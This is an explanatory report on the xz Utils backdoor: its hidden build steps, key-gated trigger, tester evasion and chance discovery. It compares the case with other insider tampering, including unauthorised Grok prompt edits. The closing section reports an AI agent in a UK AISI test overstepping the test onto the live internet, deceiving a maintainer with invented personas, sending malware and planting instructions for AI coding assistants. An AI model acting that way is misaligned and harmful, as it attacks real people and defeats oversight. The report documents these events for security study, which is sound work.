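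Freund found that the loader processed liblzma before sshd itself, so the table entry the attacker wanted to change was not there yet. The backdoor therefore registered an audit hook, a loader feature that lets other code watch each connection as the loader makes it. sshd calls RSA_public_decrypt, a function in an encryption library, to check a signature when a user logs in with an RSA key, a common type of login key. When the loader reached that function, the backdoor wrote the address of its own function into the table entry and removed the hook. The loader then locked the table with the wrong address in it.

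None of this was in the source code that a reviewer could read. The resolvers in the repository did what they were supposed to. A packager who looked at the library's list of functions would have found little sign of the backdoor, especially in 5.6.1, where the attacker had removed the function names that could have revealed it.

Testers had the best chance of noticing the backdoor, and the attacker had planned for them. The backdoor stayed inactive unless the program was running as /usr/sbin/sshd and its environment had a language setting but no terminal setting. A server that starts sshd automatically meets those conditions. An engineer who starts it from a terminal usually does not, because terminals create the terminal setting. Freund at first saw no slowdown when he started sshd outside systemd. Using the loader's debugging options or some debuggers also kept the backdoor inactive.

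### A key that kept everyone else out

The attacker's function was already in place when a computer connected, and it checked every RSA login. The attacker's command travelled inside the RSA key that the connecting computer presented. According to Przymus and Durieux, the command was in one part of the key, a large number that the connecting computer can choose freely.

The backdoor ran only commands that carried a valid digital signature. Patrakov (2024) relayed this preliminary analysis from Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who was following other people's work on the code. The backdoor contained only a public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Making them requires the matching private key. If the signature was valid, the backdoor passed the command to the operating system before the login was complete. Otherwise the ordinary login check went ahead. The signature also had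 to cover the server's own identifying key, so a command recorded on one server would not have worked on another.

Valsorda described the backdoor as a way to run commands, not a way to bypass the login. A year later, Przymus and Durieux listed a second function that let the attacker log in with any password, which also required the private key.

A tester could therefore have tried every kind of valid and invalid login and received the correct answer each time, though half a second late. Even a rival attacker who had fully decoded the backdoor could not have used it on other people's servers. Strangers also could not have set it off by accident and left traces for an administrator to find.

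### The false explanation for the Valgrind errors

The first public symptom of the backdoor appeared on 4 March 2024, when Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for misuse of memory, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions. The errors pointed to the function where the backdoor started. Freund explains that they occurred because the memory layout in some configurations differed from the one the injected code was written for.

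Jia Tan was lucky to have a real bug as cover for repairing the backdoor. Version 5.6.0 was the first release with ifunc, and it had been crashing on Gentoo since its release. Gentoo did not connect sshd to liblzma, and Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* attributes the crashes to ifunc, not to the backdoor. On 5 March, Jia Tan committed two fixes for the ifunc bug, which seem genuine. On 8 March, Jia Tan committed a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors, which Cox calls "a misdirection, but an effective one". Jia Tan made the actual repair on 9 March by replacing the two test files. According to the commit message, the originals had used random data from Jia Tan's own machine, and a fixed starting value would make them easier to recreate.

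The commit of 9 March was certainly malicious, since it replaced the hidden code and gave a false reason for the change. To a reviewer, it looked like a maintainer improving the project's records. Packagers and testers saw a prompt response to a complaint and a new release the same day.

The attacker seems to have realised that changing existing test files without an obvious need was risky. The scripts in 5.6.1 could search any test file for marked sections and run the code in them. Jia Tan could then have made the next update just by adding another file. Cox found no file with those marks, so the attacker had not yet used this feature.

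### The Landlock typo

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up access to files it does not need, which limits the damage if someone takes control of the program. On 26 February 2024, two days after the first backdoored release, Jia Tan committed a change to the way the build detects Landlock. The build tries to compile a tiny test program that uses Landlock, and it includes Landlock support only if that works. Jia Tan's version of the test program had a stray full stop at the start of a line, so it could never compile and the build always left Landlock out.

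The commit record that Velvindron (2024) posted in the oss-security discussion shows the change and Collin's repair of 30 March, in the title of which he called the check sabotaged. According to the record and Collin's notes, the typo was in the files for CMake, an alternative build system, although Cox places it in the configure script. The backdoor targeted packages built with the configure script, so the typo probably did not affect them.

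A reviewer would have had to notice one dot, and a packager or tester would have seen only a common message saying that the system lacked a feature. The dot could pass for a typo on its own, but it was almost certainly deliberate given who added it and when, and Collin treats it that way. Nobody has explained what it was for. Cox points out that Landlock protected the xz command and not liblzma, which suggests preparation for some other attack. Collin's notes connect eight commits with the backdoor and list this one separately, so the usual count of eight malicious commits leaves out at least one act of sabotage.

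### The changes people still dispute

The ifunc patches of June 2023 and the change to Google's fuzz testing two weeks later are harder to judge. Lins and colleagues treat the patches as essential to the attack. A commenter on an LWN article objected that a library has other ways to run code when a program loads it. Freund replied that those would have been harder or noisier because, as far as he could tell, they run after the table has become read-only. In a later message to the oss-security list, Bachmeyer (2024) was still unsure whether the attacker needed ifunc.

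Bachmeyer suspected that the ifunc setting served as a hidden flag to keep the backdoor out of Google's test builds. Ifunc works badly with some testing tools, which gave Jia Tan a good excuse to ask Google to test xz without it. The backdoor's installation script stopped if ifunc was off.

The theory fits the code, but the flag would have been redundant. Google's service builds xz from the repository, which never contained the altered build file, and it does not make Debian or RPM packages. Those builds would not have contained the backdoor even with ifunc enabled. Perhaps the attacker had not decided on these conditions by July 2023, or wanted an extra safeguard. The change also kept the new ifunc code out of automated testing.

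Google's reviewers had no reason to refuse the request. According to Lins and colleagues, an automatic check labelled it ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz and had contributed to its testing setup before. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their project the service tests.

Two other changes have a worse reputation than they deserve. Jia Tan added build-to-host.m4 to the list of files the repository ignores, which Lins and colleagues call an essential preparation. Collin concluded in his review that the entry was correct, since developers generate that file and don't need to store it. Jia Tan could also have kept the altered copy out of the repository by not adding it. LWN counts an edit to the project's security policy among the hostile changes, as an attempt to contain the disclosure of flaws. Collin had already asked Jia Tan to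 simplify related pages and found this edit reasonable. They disagreed only about how long people should keep a reported flaw private. Collin thought 21 to 30 days was enough, and Jia Tan wanted to keep 90.

### Which steps the attack needed

Lins and colleagues describe the attack as a critical path with five stages: building trust, preparation, injecting the backdoor, deployment and exploitation. They call the stages essential, which would mean that blocking any one of them would have stopped the attack, but they did not test whether it could have worked without a given step. They assembled the path from other people's early analyses and describe their own views on what might have broken it as speculation. The forensic findings give a rough idea of which steps the attack needed, and the answer differs even between steps in the same stage.

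| Step | Would blocking it have stopped this attack? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan gains the right to publish releases | Yes | An outsider could not have put the altered build file into an official tarball |
| Hidden material enters the test files | Yes | The files held both the scripts and the compiled backdoor |
| Altered build file goes into the tarball | Yes | Nothing else unpacked the test files |
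| liblzma uses ifunc | Yes, at least for a time | The script stopped without it, though a noisier method might have replaced it |
| Debian or Fedora packages the release | Yes | The script ignored other kinds of build |
| sshd loads liblzma | Yes | The backdoor would have had no access to logins |
| Google's fuzz testing runs without ifunc | Probably not | Other conditions already kept the backdoor out of those builds |
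| Repository ignores build-to-host.m4 | No | Jia Tan could simply have left the file out |
| Typo switches off Landlock detection | No | Landlock protected a different program |
| Hans Jansen asks Debian to update | Not for 5.6.0 | Debian had packaged that version a month before the request |

These answers apply to the attack as Jia Tan carried it out. The attacker had already dealt with a renamed file and a round of memory errors, and might have dealt with more. If an obstacle had appeared in the summer of 2023, the attacker would have had months to redesign the attack. In March 2024, with Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04 due within weeks, the same obstacle would probably have made the attacker miss both releases.

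Some steps would also have been easier to replace than others. Jia Tan chose the hiding place, and Bachmeyer suggests that a similar backdoor could sit in a different package and use the installed copy of xz to unpack itself. The right to publish releases, the distributions' decision to package them and the link between sshd and liblzma all depended on other people. Without any one of these, the attacker would have needed a new way to win someone's trust, or a new target.

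Hank Leininger and others searched a large collection of packages for code like that in xz and found only xz itself and false alarms. Bachmeyer expected this result, since the outer layers of the backdoor were suited to a compression project with odd test files. An attack on another kind of software would have to look different, so a search for the same text would almost certainly miss it.

Another attacker would be more likely to copy the way the backdoor was hidden than its code. Jia Tan put the harmful part in files that people had good reasons not to read, so reviewing the repository did not reveal it. The instructions that activated it were only in the released version, which was expected to differ somewhat from the repository, and few people checked the differences. The backdoor became active only under narrow conditions that ordinary testing rarely met, and without the private key,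 a tester could not have triggered the harmful behaviour even on an exact copy of a target server. Each of these obstacles worked against a different check, so a project that improved only one could still have missed the backdoor.

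## How it was found, and what a chance discovery implies

Andres Freund, who found the backdoor, develops the database PostgreSQL and has long specialised in its performance. He did not work on xz, on OpenSSH or for a Linux distribution. In March 2024 he was testing a colleague's change to PostgreSQL that would speed up reading from disk, and he had to check that it did not slow down queries whose data was already in memory. On the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024), he put the slowdown he was measuring at 1 or 2%. He needed an otherwise idle machine to detect a difference that small.

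### From a noisy benchmark to xz

His results varied more than he liked, so he looked at what else was running and saw sshd processes using a surprising amount of processor time. The machine was open to the internet, where automated scanners constantly try to log in to any machine they can reach. But these attempts failed immediately because the usernames were wrong, so they should have used almost no processor time.

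Freund ran a profiler, a tool that records which code the processor is executing. Most of the time went to code inside liblzma that the profiler could not match to any function name, although sshd had nothing to compress. In a comment on LWN less than three hours after the disclosure, he wrote that he had then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from a few weeks before. According to The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), PostgreSQL's automated tests had started failing with memory errors around 27 February. He had looked into it but could not work through the obfuscated build in the time he had, so he suppressed the warning and hoped the next version would fix it.

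Freund said on the same podcast that he measured the login delay only after the processor use had made him suspicious. This corrected the popular story that he noticed logging in took half a second too long. According to his disclosure, a login attempt with a nonexistent username took 0.299 seconds before the update and 0.807 seconds after it. The connecting program used 0.202 seconds of computing time in both cases, so it spent the extra half second waiting for the server.

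He later found a quick way to check, without logging in, whether the backdoor was running. With the backdoor active, sshd took about half a second to print its help text, compared with about a hundredth of a second without it.

### Where the half second went

To redirect a function in sshd, the backdoor first had to find it in memory. It searched the symbol tables, which list the names and addresses of the functions in a program and its libraries, and checked every name, character by character, against an encoded structure. A plain list of the names it wanted would have been simpler, but a readable list inside a compression library would have given the backdoor away. sshd starts a fresh copy of itself for each connection, so even a scanner's failed login set off the whole search again.

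Freund thought most of this work was unnecessary. He told Oxide and Friends that the few lookups needed at start-up might have taken tens of milliseconds, and that the backdoor could have left the rest until the attacker connected. He also said he probably would not have noticed anything if there had been less obfuscation.

An ordinary debugging session would have hidden the delay, because the backdoor stayed inactive in a terminal and under some debugging tools. When Freund asked for the loader's own timing statistics, the half second disappeared, so the standard tool for measuring start-up time showed nothing wrong. He also built xz from the archive that GitHub generates, which was clean. Even when he rebuilt the right source, the backdoor was sometimes missing because its build steps could fail if too many ran in parallel.

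He got past the terminal check by starting sshd with an environment that contained only a language setting. He also used Intel Processor Trace, a processor feature that records the exact path a program takes without slowing it much. He recorded one run with the backdoor active and one without, and looked for the point where they diverged. He became convinced that something was badly wrong when he saw that the build compiled one file twice and replaced the first result with another about 50 kilobytes larger.

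### The race of February and March 2024

While a warning Freund had suppressed remained in his test system, Jia Tan was trying to get the release into distributions before anyone examined it closely. This table combines the dates from Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

| Date in 2024 | Jia Tan and Hans Jansen | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Jia Tan publishes 5.6.0 | Gentoo users report crashes |
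| 26–28 February | Jia Tan starts asking Fedora to update | Debian adds 5.6.0 to unstable |
| 29 February | | A contributor proposes that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma |
| 4–5 March | Jia Tan fixes the Gentoo crashes | Valgrind errors appear on Red Hat's distributions; systemd accepts the proposal; Debian moves 5.6.0 to testing |
| 8–9 March | Jia Tan gives a false explanation for the Valgrind errors, repairs the backdoor and publishes 5.6.1 | |
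| 25–27 March | Jansen asks Debian to take 5.6.1 | Debian takes it |
| 28 March | Jia Tan asks Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 | Freund reports the backdoor privately; Debian goes back to 5.4.5 |
| 29 March | | Freund publishes his findings |

Jia Tan responded to the Gentoo crashes by helping to investigate them. In the crash report at Gentoo (2024), the developer Sam James first suspected a compiler fault, and about 15 minutes later he had reproduced the crash and was talking to Jia Tan. Two days later James filed *xz-utils segfaults when built with -fprofile-generate* (2024) with the developers of the GCC compiler, and thanked Jia Tan for reducing the problem to a smaller example. The help was real, and it also kept Jia Tan in close contact with people examining the start-up code that the backdoor used.

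Fedora accidentally disabled the backdoor while trying to fix one of its symptoms. Jones, the Red Hat engineer whom Jia Tan had been emailing, explained that switching off ifunc to deal with the Valgrind errors also kept the malicious code out of the build. Version 5.6.1 removed the errors, so the workaround was no longer needed, but by then Fedora 40 was in its pre-beta freeze. In his words, "we got lucky for F40, not so much for F41". He also thought it very unlikely that his team would have found the backdoor even after days of inspecting the tarball.

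Freund could not report his discovery in the usual way, because the project's security contact was Jia Tan. He wrote to Debian's security team and then to a private list for distributions. Red Hat says Debian's team passed the news to Red Hat's security staff. Freund published a day later. Some people thought even a day was too long, since an attacker might already be using the backdoor, but Freund wanted distributions to have a fixed package ready. Nobody yet knew that the backdoor required a private key, and he worried that any criminal who decoded it could use it. The remedy was simple, since an older version of the library worked just as well.

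### How far the bad versions had spread

The backdoored releases had mostly reached people who choose to run very new software. They were in the test versions of Debian and Fedora and in two openSUSE products that update continuously, Tumbleweed and MicroOS. Meissner (2024), in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*, wrote that both products had included the bad version from 7 to 28 March. SUSE builds its enterprise system separately, and changes in Tumbleweed do not automatically reach it.

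It was less clear who had received the update in Fedora 40. A reader of Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* pointed out that its account seemed to contradict Red Hat's advisory. The reply was that some early users of Fedora 40 might have received the update automatically from the testing repositories, depending on when they first used that version. According to LWN, Freund had apparently found the backdoor before anyone exploited it, though it was too early to be certain.

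Copies of the backdoor remained after the distributions had gone back to older versions of xz Utils. A Docker image is a ready-made set of files for starting an isolated program called a container, and Docker Hub is the main public library of these images. In August 2025 the security firm Binarly reported in *Persistent Risk* (2025) finding 12 Debian images there that still contained the backdoor, most of them labelled 11 March 2024. It also listed 24 images that other people had built on top of these, four of them under the latest available label for that image. It's FOSS describes 35 further images, but it appears to have misread Binarly's total of "more than 35".

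The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories, and Binarly checked only a hand-made list of those likely to use Debian. It did not look at images built on the 24, or at images from Fedora or openSUSE.

In *Docker Hub Debian image contains CVE-2024-3094 backdoor*, Haruyama (2025) asked Debian's cloud team to remove ten of the images. The team replied within 15 minutes that it did not maintain them and told him whom to contact. According to It's FOSS, Debian declined to remove the images because they were too old and not really dangerous. The danger is small, since an attacker would need the private key and a network connection to a container running SSH. Binarly only partly agreed with the refusal. The four current labels support its view, because someone could still have been starting new containers from them 17 months after the images were made.

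### Was it luck?

Freund has never claimed much credit. He ended his comment on LWN with "Really required a lot of coincidences". In an interview for NPR's *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* (2024), the host quoted his remark that "we got unreasonably lucky here".

He has listed several coincidences that helped him find the backdoor. In other PostgreSQL release cycles he had spent this period reviewing code, so he might not have been benchmarking at all. His machine's server processor had slower cores than a modern laptop's, and he had turned off its automatic speed boost to get steadier results, so each burst of activity lasted longer. He had also disabled password logins. If he hadn't, he might have attributed the processor time to encryption. Finally, he compiled his test builds with frame pointers, an option that makes profiling easier. This happened to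 break the backdoor's assumptions about memory and caused the Valgrind errors he saw.

Timing also helped. Debian still had 5.6.0 when Freund saw the sshd processes, and he doubted that he would have identified the backdoor in 5.6.1. The later version no longer caused the Valgrind errors, and the attacker had removed the function names that let Freund connect those errors with what he saw in the profiler. Debian adopted 5.6.1 the day before Freund sent his report.

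Bryan Cantrill, a host of Oxide and Friends, was inclined to credit the discovery less to luck than to Freund being someone who investigates strange behaviour. Freund also had time to investigate, because his job let him keep some days clear of meetings, and he spent most of one on sshd. An LWN reader argued more broadly that a backdoor in open-source software carries a high risk for the attacker, because one curious person can expose the whole operation. Once Freund suspected something, he could compare the repository with the tarball and look up who had added the test files. After he published, others did the analysis he could not do himself, and within about a week they had found the check for the attacker's key.

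Cantrill suggested that openness had forced the attacker into the complicated design that made the backdoor slow. Freund disagreed. He said the tricks that hid the code in the build did not affect the backdoor's speed, and that the attacker could probably have put everything in the public repository without anyone noticing.

The argument from several independent anomalies is weaker than it looks. The Gentoo crashes came from an ordinary bug. The Valgrind errors at Fedora and in Freund's own tests shared a cause, since Fedora had recently made frame pointers its default. So the backdoor had two visible side effects at run time, the memory errors and the processor use. Jia Tan had already fixed the memory errors, which people at both Fedora and PostgreSQL had seen without discovering the cause. Freund gave up in February, though he had the same skills and the same open code as when he later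 found the backdoor.

Luck therefore mostly affected when the backdoor was found. Freund has wavered on how long it could have survived, but he doubts that a half-second delay would have gone unexplained for years. The attacker did not need years, though, because Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04 were due in April. If someone else had noticed the delay in June, the backdoor could already have been on production servers.

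### If the code had been faster

If the attacker had cut the search from half a second to five milliseconds in a later version, the processor time used by 120 failed logins an hour would have fallen from a minute to 0.6 seconds, which is easy to miss even on an idle machine. With the memory errors also gone, neither symptom that led Freund to xz would have remained. He raised this possibility on the podcast and thought the most realistic route to discovery would then have been a break-in. Someone investigating a hacked server might have traced the intrusion to sshd. The backdoor would have been found only after it had done harm, and only if the attacker used it carelessly or often enough for someone to notice.

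The systemd change might not have protected users either. It would have removed the link between sshd and liblzma in later versions of the distributions, but it would probably have come too late for the two releases due in April.

The same change may also have helped by making the attacker hurry. Freund suspected this too, and told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that without the rush the slow code might never have been released. If so, people who were reducing sshd's dependencies as a general precaution helped to expose an attack they knew nothing about. But the code may also have been slow because the attacker never measured its speed. Either way, the slowdown was an avoidable mistake, and a more careful attacker might leave no such trace. For example, an AI model with a backdoor in its weights may not run any slower.

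### Estimating the campaigns nobody caught

Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft, asked on the same podcast how many such backdoors had gone undetected if this one was so hard to find. We could estimate the number if we knew what share of campaigns people catch. If that share is d, each known campaign implies about (1 − d)/d unknown ones. One known case would then imply about one unknown campaign if d is 0.5 and nine if d is 0.1.

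We can learn almost nothing about d from one case. For each value of d below, N is 1/d, the total number of campaigns that would produce one known case on average. The last column gives the probability of catching exactly one of those N campaigns, N × d × (1 − d)^(N − 1), if each has the same independent chance of discovery.

| Share caught (d) | Total campaigns (N) | Unknown campaigns | Probability of exactly one catch |
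|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 0.37 |

Between the second row and the last, the number of unknown campaigns rises from 1 to 99, but the probability of seeing exactly one known case falls only from 0.50 to 0.37. That result is less than three times as likely under perfect detection as it is when each campaign has a one in a hundred chance of being detected. Anyone who prefers one row to another is relying on some other belief, such as how many organisations would spend two years on such a project.

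We know about the xz campaign only because Freund caught it, so its discovery can't be used to estimate d, the probability that such a campaign is caught. Every campaign we can discuss in this way has been caught, whether d is 0.9 or 0.01. The discovery would be informative if somebody had picked xz from a complete list of campaigns before knowing how it would end. Someone who initially considered every value of d equally likely would then have an average estimate of two-thirds after one success, and would be 95% sure that d was above 0.22.

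Even with an exact value of d, the number of undetected campaigns could vary widely. If campaigns come one after another and each has a 10% chance of discovery, an average of nine go undetected before the first discovery. There is a 10% chance that none go undetected and a 12% chance that at least 20 do.

A single d is also a simplification, because a backdoor that adds half a second to each login is easier to find than one that adds five milliseconds. The cases we know about are therefore probably clumsier than those we don't. The share also depends on when we count, since a campaign unknown today may be discovered next year. And some attempts end before anyone plants a backdoor. Freund suspected that the group behind xz had first tried to become maintainers of several projects and may have dropped the others once it had access to this one. He doubted that anyone could ever find those attempts,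 since plenty of genuine users are just as rude to maintainers and many contributors stop contributing.

Freund wrote on Mastodon, as AndresFreundTec, that he expected many more such attacks, some of them more successful. He later told the Microsoft podcast that few projects offer this much access to this many machines, perhaps ten among those that sshd depended on, and that people would now watch them more closely. The small number of such projects limits how many attacks as serious as xz could be hidden in sshd's dependencies, but attackers could still gain something valuable from thousands of less central projects.

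Better estimates of d would need different evidence. An organisation could plant harmless changes in its own software and count how many its reviewers find, which would measure d for those reviewers and that sort of change. Researchers could also search the same set of packages with two unrelated methods. If one found 10 backdoors, the other found 8 and 4 were on both lists, the total would be about 10 × 8 / 4, or 20, with about 6 still undiscovered. This second approach can't be applied to xz, because one backdoor discovered once gives no overlap to count.

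## Other cases of tampering by trusted people and accounts

Three years before Jia Tan's first patch to xz, a stranger took over a JavaScript package named event-stream and turned it into a tool for stealing bitcoin, all within about two months. The package handled streams of data, and 3,931 other packages depended on it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, owned 422 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, and had hardly worked on this one for two years.

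Grander and Tal reconstruct the takeover from public records in *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor*. On 5 August 2018, someone using the name Antonio Macias published a small, harmless package called flatmap-stream. A GitHub user named right9ctrl then offered to help Tarr with event-stream and to build the new package into it. Tarr agreed and gave right9ctrl full publishing rights. After a few harmless changes in early September, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on flatmap-stream, then removed the dependency a week later in a new major version. A malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared on 5 October. Most event-stream users were still on the older line and received it automatically, while anyone who inspected the newest version would have found nothing wrong.

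The hiding place was much like the one in xz. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the malicious code read encrypted data from a file disguised as test data. It tried to decrypt the data using the description of whatever program a developer was building, and only the description of Copay, a bitcoin wallet, worked. Inside Copay, it collected the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. This protection was far weaker than the one in xz because the key was public text. A GitHub user tried the descriptions of npm packages one after another until "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet" decrypted the data.

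As with xz, a side effect led to the discovery. The malicious code called an outdated decryption function, which made a new version of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, print a warning. A developer reported the warning on 29 October, and on 20 November another user traced it to an attack. That was 46 days after the malicious release, compared with 34 for xz. Grander and Tal think that without the warning nobody would have noticed for a long time. By the time of the discovery, Copay had shipped the code to its users in several versions, so this attacker got further than Jia Tan apparently did.

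Grander and Tal also believe that the attack took months of preparation, but the visible part was short because Tarr had lost interest in the package and was glad to give it away. Collin had not lost interest in xz, so Jia Tan may have been patient partly because this maintainer required it. An attacker with many possible targets could look for a maintainer who requires less patience.

### Asking for control without earning it

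Two and a half weeks after the xz disclosure, two open-source foundations warned that someone might be trying the same thing elsewhere. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024) described a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The senders used different names and overlapping GitHub-associated addresses. They asked the foundation to update one of its projects to fix unspecified security flaws, and they asked to become maintainers of that project despite having done little work on it.

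Nobody got access. The Record reports that the foundation's team found suspicious patterns at two other popular JavaScript projects. ITPro's *Fears over copycat XZ-style attacks mount as open source devs targeted* reports that the foundation raised its concerns with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the senders never submitted malicious code, and impatient or self-important strangers write such emails too. The foundations called the approach a credible takeover attempt, but maintainers were watching closely for this pattern in April 2024. If this was an attack, the senders copied the pressure on Collin without first doing two years of useful work, and they failed at an organisation with rules about who may become a maintainer.

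### Minutes at a time

The attackers who tampered with AOMEI Backupper, a backup program for Windows, do not seem to have needed a colleague's trust. Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026) reports that they altered files on the company's servers for five to ten minutes at a time between April and July 2026, then restored the originals. Copies of the program that checked for updates during those minutes downloaded a backdoor. The attackers also controlled the file that listed the expected checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents to reveal changes, so the malicious package passed the check.

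ManageEngine, a maker of security software, first logged the backup program installing a remote-control tool on 28 May, on the machines of two unrelated customers. One customer reported the problem on 7 June. ManageEngine's researchers then requested the same files from AOMEI's servers and got clean ones. They caught a malicious version on 16 July, only after watching continuously. They showed it to AOMEI, which replied that its initial review had found no sign of a breach. Researchers from Google and its subsidiary Mandiant captured another malicious version on 20 July.

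IlSoftware.it's *AOMEI Backupper compromesso* notes that Google and Mandiant have not publicly established how the attackers got into the servers. They may have used a stolen password or a software flaw, and no public evidence rules out an employee. The preparation could have taken a day or a year, but the exposure was very short, which gave the attackers an advantage over Jia Tan. The bad xz archives stayed on public servers for weeks, so Freund could analyze them once he became suspicious. Someone who became suspicious of AOMEI an hour after the exposure ended had nothing to examine on its servers. The short exposure also limited the attack's reach, since most users did not check for updates during that time.

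### Theft at Google

Linwei Ding is the best-documented insider at an AI developer, and he took information without altering anything. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential designs for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and the networking hardware that connects them.

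The March 2024 indictment describes how he avoided notice. He pasted the contents of source files into a notes application on his work laptop, saved them as PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs. While he was in China promoting a company he had founded, an intern scanned his badge at the office to make it appear that he was at work. Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023, but it found the main set only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of that company, about 19 months after the first upload.

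A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, a judge overturned the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), ruling that the evidence could not show that Ding "knew or intended" at the time to benefit the Chinese government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

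Ding worked at Google for about three years before he copied anything, which is longer than Jia Tan spent on xz. But no public evidence suggests that he took the job to steal, and he looks like an ordinary employee who saw an opportunity. Accounts of the trial disagree on when a Chinese start-up approached him. NDTV Profit places the talks around June 2022, and Mint places the offer several months after the uploads began, but both dates are years after Google hired him.

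The case is also weak evidence of how well Google would notice tampering. Copying a model's design requires permission to read files and doesn't change how the model works. To alter a model, an insider needs permission to change something, and changes usually leave a record that colleagues can inspect. Google's failure to notice a year of bulk copying shows a gap in its monitoring of what employees read and take out.

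### Jobs under false names

North Korea has placed many IT workers in remote jobs abroad under stolen or borrowed identities, mainly to earn foreign currency. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. In one case, an overseas participant in the scheme used a company laptop to access restricted technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

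An indictment in Atlanta, which the department announced the same day, comes closer to the xz pattern. Prosecutors say that a blockchain company there hired Kim Kwang Jin in December 2020 under a stolen identity and later gave him work that involved its digital currency. In March 2022 he allegedly changed the source code of two of the company's smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer the currency, and took about $740,000. If the charges are true, he worked under a false identity for 15 months and then used the access he had earned to make a harmful change. The indictment doesn't show whether he planned the theft from the start or decided on it later.

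An attacker in such a job also earns wages from the target while waiting, whereas Jia Tan had no visible income from xz.

Some people who enter this way act immediately. KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team in July 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. These failed to reveal that the new employee was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. By the company's account, malware began loading as soon as the work laptop arrived. Its security staff spotted the activity that evening using software that monitored the laptop, and they isolated the machine within about 25 minutes.

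### Changes to training and to instructions

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has made the clearest public accusation that an insider sabotaged AI training. In October 2024 it said that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project, and that it had dismissed him in August. Responding to online rumours, it denied that the sabotage had affected 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. It also said that its products and main language models were unaffected. In November Chinese media reported that the company was suing the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

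All of this is one party's account in a dispute. Chinese media attributed the interference to resentment over how the team allocated computing power, which would mean the grievance arose on the job. The reported harm was disrupted training and wasted work, and nobody has alleged that the intern tried to give a model a hidden behaviour. Researchers tend to notice disrupted training because their experiments stop working, whereas a model with a successful backdoor seems fine.

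xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, reported two changes in 2025 that staff had made without approval. Both affected Grok's system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and neither touched its weights. In February users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, in the belief that it would help. On 14 May Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

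The statement about the May change did not name the person responsible or give a motive, so the public has only xAI's word that nobody in charge had approved it. If that is right, one employee with ordinary access altered the behaviour of a chatbot with millions of users, and did not need long preparation to do it. The change lasted only hours because its effects were so visible. An instruction that applied only in rare circumstances would have produced far fewer complaints, though anyone who read the system prompt could still have found it.

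### An AI agent and a real maintainer

In late July 2026 an AI agent invented people to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, was measuring how well the agent could break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute made 122 test runs with seven models, gave the agents open access to the internet, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

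The worst run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent searched the public internet for terms from the fictional network, found coincidental matches, and wrongly concluded that a real project would give it a way in. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork, a network-scanning program. The agent expected a machine in the simulation to install the project's next release, so it opened a GitHub account and submitted a genuine bug fix that hid a program for downloading malware.

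Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his CV, read the change and posted a public warning. The agent denied everything, then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt, to say she had reviewed the code and found no problems. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second comment by a few minutes so the accounts would seem independent. The agent also sent five file transfers from invented senders, some containing malware and others urging the maintainer to accept the change, and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report.

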